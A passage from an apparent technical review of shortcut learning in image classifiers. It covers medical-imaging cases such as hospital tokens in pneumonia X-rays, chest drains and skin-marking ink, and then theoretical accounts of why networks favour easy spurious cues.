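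3. Raising the pneumonia score of every Mount Sinai picture therefore lowers the training loss. A network that recognised only the hospital would do best by giving every Mount Sinai patient a 34% chance of pneumonia and every NIH patient a 1% chance.
4. The held-out pictures come from the same hospitals with the same disease rates, so this habit also raises the test score.
5. At a third hospital the habit no longer helps, because all the patients share one origin.

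X-ray technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to show left or right, and these tokens differ between hospitals, which made the hospital easy to identify. Hiding the tokens might not have been enough, since the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture, on average. However, these regions came from the network's last layer, where the values for one region also depend on the surrounding picture, so some may have reflected the token too.

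To test the second step, Zech and colleagues drew five collections of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. Each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they divided the cases between the hospitals differently:

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
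| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The held-out score predicted the result at Indiana only when the disease rates at the two hospitals were equal. Developers who chose among these five networks by held-out score would have picked the one that did worst at Indiana. This experiment is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because it changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease.

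The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the pictures showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the balanced network, 0.645 to 0.819, overlaps with the intervals for all the others. So the experiment firmly establishes that unequal rates inflate the held-out score, but less firmly that they make a network worse elsewhere. In the natural data, pooling the two hospitals made the reported score misleading but showed no sign of harming the network, which had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana.

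The same problem can occur between departments of a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test X-rays. The researchers then looked through the X-rays and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

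### Scanners and hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for such cues within one collection of 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict fractures and 19 facts about the patient and the patient's care. The networks did better than chance on all of them, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority.

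The fracture network had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary held-out set, which is moderately good. To find out where this came from, the researchers built smaller test sets with about 207 fractures and a similar number of X-rays without one. They chose the X-rays without fractures so that the two groups matched on more and more variables:

| Groups matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
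| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and care variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network was no better than guessing, and the upper end of the 95% interval was only 0.58. It had apparently learned who tends to break a hip and how hospitals treat such patients, but almost nothing about the break itself. The study's perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the X-ray, but a later summary by Cajas and colleagues mistakenly describes the scanner as predicting fractures perfectly.

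Matching can make a test harder for legitimate reasons, since it picks healthy patients who resemble the injured ones, but a network that recognises the fracture itself should still do well. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with a hip-fracture network by William Gale and others, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on for that network, so the comparison is less strict, but it shows that a good classifier can still perform well after matching.

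The hidden cues could also mislead the doctors who use such a network. A doctor who knows that a patient is old and has just fallen will already suspect a fracture. If the network's warning is based on the same facts, the doctor may count them twice.

### Ink on moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 pictures and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin around them. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

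| Pictures | Melanomas recognised | Benign moles correctly cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The classifier would have looked excellent in a test on unmarked moles alone. Adding ink to the same moles raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 because the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, leaving much of the ranking unchanged. A clinic that uses a fixed threshold would still send many more healthy patients for surgery.

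The likely cause is that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, but the researchers did not confirm this. The classifier also correctly identified more benign moles in the cropped pictures than in the unmarked ones, so something else around the moles, or the closer view, must also have affected its results.

### Drains and collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung can be fatal, and doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that was trained on the NIH X-rays and had a respectable held-out AUC of 0.87 for this condition. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain.

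The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the network was better at recognising patients whom doctors had already treated than those who still needed help. Because most patients had been treated, an average over all of them mostly reflects performance on the treated group.

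*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in a network trained on CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital. The network's AUC was 0.85 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Testing at another hospital would do little to expose this shortcut, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the affected patients automatically. They grouped the test pictures of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features and compared error rates between the groups. 17% of the patients in the group with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. This saves the radiologist from searching every mistake, but someone still has to look at the groups to see what distinguishes them. The method failed to separate the weak cases in a second collection, which contained X-rays of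 shoulders, arms and hands.

A network can do worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Gale's hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see.

### COVID-19

In early 2020, many teams trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Hospitals had published few images of the new disease, so the teams often took COVID-19 cases from one source and images of healthy people or patients with other illnesses from another. In those datasets, the source of an image predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Some collections used X-rays of children as the comparison. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the resulting models recognised children instead of COVID-19.

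DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 earlier X-rays from the NIH. The second came entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain, although its positive and negative X-rays still came from separate collections. Networks trained on one set did very well on held-out X-rays from that set but much worse on the other set. Those trained on the first set lost half of their predictive performance on the second.

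DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks' performance dropped as much, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of disease in the lungs, a check they made in case the Spanish patients had tested positive without such signs.

Heat maps then pointed to the markers for left and right, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The researchers confirmed the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative picture, which divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive picture and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

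Even the performance that carried over to another data set may have come partly from shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back, in both data sets. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both, a network can use it to predict the disease and still score well on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

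Some COVID-19 networks performed about as well at other hospitals as at their own. The one in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. But at the fixed threshold its developers chose, it recognised only 45 to 52% of the COVID-19 cases in each test set, which may be too low to be useful.

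### Knee X-rays and beer

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided certain foods and drinks, which the images should not reveal. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks predicted whether patients avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63, and whether they avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73. The held-out results looked fairly good, and only the absurdity of the task showed that the networks were using a shortcut. If the researchers had tried to predict future knee pain instead, an AUC of 0.73 might have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

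The networks probably used several cues. One could be the clinic, since people's diets differ between regions, and Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already identified the clinic where a knee X-ray was taken with over 95% accuracy. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' hospital system, reports that a network could also learn the year of the X-ray, and that removing known cues helped only slightly because the networks used others instead.

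A model could predict beer drinking from a knee image through a real statistical link, because a knee also shows something of a person's age, sex and weight, all of which may go with drinking beer. The prediction would not show that beer changes the knee. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, therefore goes too far in calling such predictions obviously impossible for a model with any real understanding.

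### Two data sets from one hospital

A score can also fall sharply without any change of hospital. At the University of Chicago, a network for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from the first 9,860 whose X-rays its developers collected. Its AUC was 0.67 on 5,893 other patients from the same hospital, whose X-rays were collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. Shenouda and colleagues checked whether the patients' age, sex, vaccination or severity of illness, the equipment or the dates explained the drop, and found that none did.

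They then kept the original test patients and retrained the network 200 times, each time on a different random sample of the original training and validation patients. The AUC on the original test patients averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, always below the published 0.76. On the second data set it averaged 0.66, close to the original 0.67. The average gap between the two data sets was therefore about 0.05, roughly half the gap in the first comparison.

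Shenouda and colleagues conclude that a lucky split probably inflated the original score, but their method also accounts for some of the difference. They sampled patients with replacement, so each new training set repeated some patients and left out about 37% of the patients entirely. Training on fewer distinct patients usually lowers accuracy. But the new networks did almost as well as the original on the second data set, which suggests that this effect was small and that the original network suited its own test patients unusually well.

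The remaining gap of 0.05 is unexplained. Retraining the network on part of the second data set lowered its AUC to 0.61. This may be because it had fewer patients to learn from, but the drop also suggests that the second set was harder.

*Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) reported a considerable spread in AUC across repeated random splits of the NIH collection. The NIH initially released the images without an official split, so some differences between early published results came from the choice of test patients. Researchers need to know how much the score varies between splits within one hospital before they attribute a drop between hospitals to a shortcut.

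### What a test at another hospital can miss

Testing at an outside hospital, like testing on any other held-out set, reveals that a network relies on a cue only if the cue's link to the disease differs there. Chest drains are found with collapsed lungs almost everywhere, so such a test can miss a network's reliance on them. Zech and colleagues warn that a network using such a cue may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. To detect this reliance, developers need separate scores for patients with and without the cue, or edited images like those of Cooke and colleagues.

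A lower score at another hospital does not prove that a classifier used a shortcut, because the patients and labels may also differ. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to walk to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues' program also used a looser standard for labels at Mount Sinai than at the other two hospitals, marking an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. Even a classifier that used no shortcut would disagree with some labels after moving between these hospitals. An outside score can also be higher than the internal one, for instance if a doctor chose clear examples for the outside test and the training hospital's labels contain many errors.

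The choice of measure can make a drop in performance on outside data harder to interpret. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several networks on each of four large collections and tested them on the others. The best internal AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.94, and performance dropped significantly on outside data. The largest drop was in the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell by more than 0.5 when networks trained on a Spanish collection were tested on either of two American ones. Unlike the AUC, this measure depends on how common each disease is in the test set, so the drop reflects both a difference in disease frequency and a change in how well the networks rank patients.

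Many outside test sets are also too small to show whether a network scores lower at another hospital. The network trained on NIH pictures scored 0.725 at Indiana, but the test there had only 39 pneumonia cases and the interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807. That range is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.05 compared with its score on NIH pictures. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* reports that the score of a network that predicts the course of arthritis fell from 0.808 to 0.709 at a second hospital, in a test of only 274 cases.

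### Testing locally and again later

A successful test at one outside hospital is weak evidence of how a classifier will do at the next, which may have different scanners, patients and practices. A hospital therefore has good reason to test a classifier on its own patients before relying on it. Zech and colleagues ask for tests in real use at a variety of sites. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol from 2026, likewise treats a trial in working clinics as necessary, even though its models had internal AUCs of 0.81 to 0.82.

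One local test is not enough either, because the link between cue and disease can change later. If the emergency department at Mount Sinai had bought the same scanners as the wards, a network that used the scanner as a cue would have made different mistakes, even though neither the disease nor the network had changed. The drop at the University of Chicago also appeared at the hospital where the developers had trained the network. Repeating the test at intervals, and after any change of equipment or procedure, would catch such failures sooner.

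The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. To confirm that a classifier recognises 95% of pneumonia cases, with a margin of five percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 73 patients with pneumonia by the usual formula. Finding them takes about 210 X-rays at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia but about 7,000 at Indiana's, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each X-ray. Cases accumulate slowly for rare diseases and at small clinics, which makes frequent testing harder, and a separate score for each scanner or patient group multiplies the number of cases needed.

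A classifier that relies on drains will still pass a local test if most of the test patients have them. The hospital therefore has to include enough untreated patients and score them separately.

Developers can prevent some of these problems when they collect the training data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital should supply both positive and negative cases, so that the source of an image does not indicate the diagnosis. They also found that better data made a large difference and that changing the network's design made little.

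### Guidelines and published practice

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should keep training and test data independent, with the patient, the site and the way of acquiring the data listed as possible sources of dependence. Another is that developers should monitor devices in use. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should report how their evaluation data differ from their training data in setting, patient eligibility and outcome. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study with no outside data can still follow it.

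A classifier can rely on shortcuts even if a regulator has approved it, as the melanoma classifier did. Some developers measure whether a program helps doctors, which is closer to its real use. Badgeley and colleagues cite a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration reporting that doctors' AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 when they used OsteoDetect, a program for finding fractures. Such a trial can still contain the same cues as any other test if all its X-rays come from similar hospitals.

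Published studies have often not tested classifiers on outside data. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined 23 studies of COVID-19 diagnosis from chest images. All had tested on held-out data from their own source. Only seven, including just one of the 11 chest X-ray studies, had also used an independent data set. These studies were done in the rush of the pandemic and may be worse than average.

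External testing is still uneven in more recent work. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review from May 2026, includes a 2023 study with 2,763 patients from four sites and an external test, but also a 2024 study with 115 patients from a single hospital and no external test. Studies report errors even less often. Fraser cites a survey of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine, of which only 7% gave details of the programs' mistakes. A radiologist found the problem with chest drains by reading through such mistakes.

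## Why networks settle on the easier cue, work from 2017

Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture network learned almost nothing about the fracture itself, although Gale's network recognised fractures in the same kind of image. A network can therefore learn the intended signal, but training does not reliably lead to it. Most explanations start from the fact that many rules fit the training images equally well. Training tends to reach rules based on large, simple cues first, and if a network can memorise the images where such a cue fails, further training does little to stop it relying on that cue.

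### Random labels

A network too small to store its training pictures would have to find some regularity in them, so limited capacity might explain why networks do well on new pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, published the following year, ruled this out. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. One of them, a small version of a design called Inception, had these scores:

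| Labels | Restrictions on training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping, penalty on large weights | 100% | 89.1% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten labels gives 10% accuracy. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Other networks also fitted labels attached to images of pure noise.

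Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any n pictures any labels, where d is the number of values in a picture. Their construction reduces each picture to a single number and sorts the pictures by that number. It then adds one unit per picture that outputs zero for every earlier picture, so the weight on that unit can set the picture's score without changing the earlier scores. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception.

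The usual restrictions on training do not explain the good test scores either. Removing all of them on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning procedure that generalises well without choosing from a simple class of models. Training must therefore favour some kinds of weight settings over others among the many that fit the training pictures. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. It helps networks do well on a random held-out set, but it does not necessarily lead them to the intended signal.

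### Texture and shape

In their 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes. The first is that the data contain cues that tend to coincide with a label, such as grass behind most cows. The second is that standard training rewards any feature that separates the labels, even if it has little to do with what defines the object. They compare this with an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls but were using the smell of the paint.

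Texture is an example of a feature that belongs to the object but does not define it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only objects and textures that four ImageNet networks could already recognise separately. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 labels, and the networks classified the same pictures. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

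| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These figures leave out a substantial number of answers that matched neither, because some of the combined pictures were hard to recognise.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which a program had repainted every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The same design could therefore learn shapes, but ordinary ImageNet pictures had not made it necessary. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. A network can therefore score well on the ordinary test set after learning very little about shape.

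### A model with two cues

A model with only two weights shows how training can pick up an unreliable cue when a perfect one is available. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The intended cue x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ is three times as large, and equals 3y in 90% of the pictures and −3y in the rest. The classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "cow" if s is positive. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which is the two-label form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Each step changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the average over all pictures of

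y · xᵢ / (1 + e^(ys))

The factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, this probability is 0.5 for every picture. The average of y · x₁ is 1, and the average of y · x₂ is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. The first step therefore changes the weights in proportion to 0.5 for the intended cue and 1.2 for the shortcut.

With a step size of 1, these numbers are the new weights. In an ordinary picture, the intended cue adds 0.5 to the score of the correct label and the shortcut adds 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. In an exception, the shortcut counts against the correct label, so the score is 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1 and the classifier gets the picture wrong. The classifier is right on 90% of the pictures, as often as the shortcut.

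A larger cue receives a larger weight and also contributes more per unit of weight. Even a shortcut that was right only 60% of the time would therefore contribute 0.9 after the first step, more than the perfect cue's 0.5.

Further training corrects the mistake. The classifier now gives the wrong label a probability of 0.02 for ordinary pictures and 0.96 for exceptions, so the exceptions have the most influence on the next step, even though they are a tenth of the pictures. That step lowers the shortcut's weight from 1.2 to 0.96 and raises the intended cue's weight from 0.5 to 0.61. After ten steps the classifier labels every picture correctly.

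The shortcut's influence fades very slowly after that. Its contribution settles near ½ · ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.1, while the intended cue's contribution keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The shortcut's contribution falls to a tenth of the intended cue's after about 100,000 steps and to a twentieth after about six billion. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that this decline, of order 1/ln t after training time t, holds for a class of similar tasks. The decline is slower when the shortcut agrees with the label more often.

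They also looked for this effect in neural networks. They began with training pictures in which an added cue matched the label exactly half the time. Then they duplicated the pictures where it matched until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The network relied more on the cue after this change, even though the duplicates gave it no new pictures to fit.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-cue model, only the intended cue can fit the exceptions, so training eventually shifts the classifier towards it. Real networks can memorise the exceptions instead. To model this, suppose there are 100 training pictures, 90 ordinary and 10 exceptions. Each picture also contains a detail of size 10, such as a pattern of noise, that no other picture shares, and the classifier has a separate weight for each detail.

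Many settings of the weights now fit the training pictures perfectly. If training with the logistic loss continues long enough, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution. This is the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives the correct label of every training picture a score of at least 1. Here it divides the score as follows, with figures rounded:

| Contribution to the correct label's score | Ordinary picture | Exception |
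|---|---|---|
| Intended cue | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Private detail | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared weights add up to 0.30, whereas using the intended cue alone would take a weight of 1. The classifier has learned no weights for a new picture's private details, so its score depends only on the two cues. The score is 0.80 for new ordinary pictures but −0.21 for new exceptions, so the classifier gets the exceptions wrong.

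This classifier correctly labels 100% of its training pictures, 90% of a random held-out set, and 10% of a set with the shortcut reversed. It has memorised the exceptions and uses the shortcut for everything else. Developers would see a ten-point gap between training and held-out accuracy, which looks like ordinary memorisation and does not reveal the fall to 10%.

Nagarajan and colleagues showed that this can happen even without private details. The intended signal in a real picture is spread over many numbers, and in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, fitting more pictures with it required larger weights. Let W_all be the overall size of the weights needed to fit every picture by the intended signal, and W_min the size needed to fit only the exceptions. If exceptions are rare, W_min is much smaller. The cheaper solution is then to use the shortcut for most pictures and the intended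 signal for the exceptions. For a shortcut of size 1, they proved roughly that its weight w in the max-margin solution satisfies

w ≥ 1 − 2 · √( W_min / W_all )

If W_min is less than a sixteenth of W_all, w is above 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a picture's score by more than 1, which is enough to misclassify any picture that had only the minimum score.

As the share of exceptions shrinks, W_min also shrinks and the classifier relies more on the shortcut. Consistent with this, the researchers found that a linear classifier of MNIST digits did worse on a reversed test set as they strengthened an added cue in training. They also drew a coloured line on CIFAR-10 images, with the colour correlated with the label only in training. A neural network lost at least 10% in accuracy when the correlation was removed. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the researchers expect deep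 networks to fail in other ways too.

### The loss function

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the loss function causes networks to rely on shortcuts. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. Each example had an intended cue of size 1 that was always right, a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 values of random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. On a test set where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

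The model was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others, so it would have scored about 84% on a random held-out set. With 300 weights, it could not have memorised arbitrary labels for all 1,000 training examples, but it only needed to memorise the hundred or so where the shortcut disagreed with the label.

Puli and colleagues explain why noise is enough for a classifier to fit the exceptions. The classifier can multiply each exception's noise pattern by its label, add up the results, and use the sum as weights. An exception's own pattern then raises its score by an amount that grows with the number of noise values, d. These weights affect other examples' scores only by chance, with a spread that grows as √d. With enough noise values, the classifier can therefore fit the exceptions without disturbing the rest.

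The logistic loss allows a classifier to rely on the shortcut because it never penalises a score for being too high. A classifier based on the intended cue alone would give every example the same score, whereas one that relies on the shortcut gives higher scores to examples where the shortcut holds than to those where it fails. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear classifier in their task can use only the intended cue if it must give all training examples the same score and has fewer weights than examples. They therefore propose losses that rise again once a score passes a threshold.

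Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, offers some support. Hidayat placed black MNIST digits on photographs, using a separate set of photographs for each digit, then tested networks on digits whose backgrounds came from another digit's set. With eight backgrounds per digit, a small network trained with squared error was right 71.3% of the time, 33 points more than the same network trained with cross-entropy. Squared error penalises outputs above the target as well as below it, so the result fits the argument. But with 64 backgrounds per digit, where the shortcut was harder to learn, cross-entropy did slightly better.

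### Simple cues

The shortcut in the two-cue model has the advantage of size, but other experiments test cues that are easier because they need less computation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined two pictures into one, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four kinds of network classified these pictures perfectly. Replacing the vehicles at random made no difference to their answers, while replacing the digits at random reduced them to guessing, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

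The researchers also tested whether a simple cue could displace more accurate ones. They used artificial data in which a straight boundary on one cue was right 95% of the time. The other cues predicted the label perfectly, but only with a boundary made of several pieces. Networks trained on those cues alone reached 100% on the test data. Networks trained with the simple cue as well relied on it exclusively and scored 94 to 95%. Their training accuracy was 98 to nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple cue got wrong.

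This result matters for held-out validation because Shah and colleagues had trained networks with many combinations of settings and kept the ones with the best validation accuracy. A network that used the perfect cues would have had higher validation accuracy, but the search did not produce one.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a way to predict, before training a network, which cue it will use. They ran pictures through a network with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read an object's colour, shape or texture from the network's internal features. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these cues both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network mainly represented the one that had been easier to read before training. Sometimes the other cue became harder to read than it had been before training.

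In a second experiment, each example was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy cue, which a weighted sum could extract, and the second half contained a harder one, which required combining several values. The harder cue was right 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when the easy cue was right only 80% of the time.

Which cue a network uses depends on the dataset, so networks do not have a fixed preference for texture. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, whereas the experiment with the elephant-skinned cat found a preference for texture. Hermann and Lampinen used artificial textures and made each pair of cues equally reliable, but nobody controls how well texture and shape predict the labels in ImageNet.

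### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a cue's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). They measured shortcut bias as how much more a network relied on the more available cue than the best possible classifier would. This comparison matters because some reliance on an imperfect cue is sensible if the intended cue is imperfect too.

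In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the two were equally reliable, a network relied more on the larger shape, and the bias grew with the difference in size. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network was biased towards the circle even if it was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than objects do, so this bias may partly explain why networks use backgrounds.

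The researchers tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As they strengthened the link between background and label, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on those pictures.

The bias also grew with the number of layers, and linear models showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a very wide linear network has no such bias, while a network with one layer of ReLU units does. (A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.) They conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks of this kind.

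This seems to conflict with the work of Nagarajan, Puli and their colleagues, whose linear classifiers relied heavily on shortcuts. However, Hermann and colleagues built each example in their main experiments from only two cues, so a linear model had no spare values with which to memorise exceptions. Puli's examples had 298 spare values. A linear model therefore avoids one cause of shortcuts, but it can still rely on them when it has spare values for memorising exceptions.

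Researchers disagree about how to define an easy cue. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposals, including cues that vary slowly across the input, that a smaller model can learn, or that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how closely a label matches the patterns a network learns fastest, including on realistic datasets. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut either.

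The definition of "easy" matters because an explanation becomes circular if the word only means "what networks learn first". Hermann and Lampinen's measure avoids this because it can be taken before training. But much of the evidence comes from artificial images because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), the features are easier to identify there. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the shortcuts in real datasets are simple by their definition.

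### Underspecification

The same training procedure can produce classifiers that follow different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The models may differ only in their random starting weights. Stress tests, which change the data in a chosen way, can reveal differences that the held-out score does not.

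In the cow-and-camel collection, where 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, these three classifiers all have the same held-out score:

| Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds | Random held-out set | Backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 97% | 57% | 95% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Developers who choose by held-out accuracy have no reason to prefer any of the three networks. If repeated training produced all three, a stress test with reversed backgrounds would let developers choose the third.

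Training a network several times and choosing the best run helps only if the runs differ, because developers have nothing better to choose if every run learns the same shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on an easy cue had more similar internal features from run to run than networks trained on a hard one. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles, which average the answers of independently trained networks, still used only the simplest cue.

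Hidayat found that ensembles helped in some conditions. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy on the reassigned backgrounds from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four backgrounds, where the shortcut was easier, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, a single network already exceeded 91%. The two findings are compatible if ensembles help only when a shortcut is hard enough that different runs rely on it to different degrees, though the experiments also used different data and networks.

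### Low frequencies, architecture and learning rate

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied easy cues in pictures where the intended signal is a texture, including textiles, ground surfaces, galaxies, AI-generated pictures and microscope slides of tissue. They broke each picture down into wave patterns, from low frequencies (gradual changes such as shading) to high frequencies (fine detail). Networks trained on the full pictures relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies.

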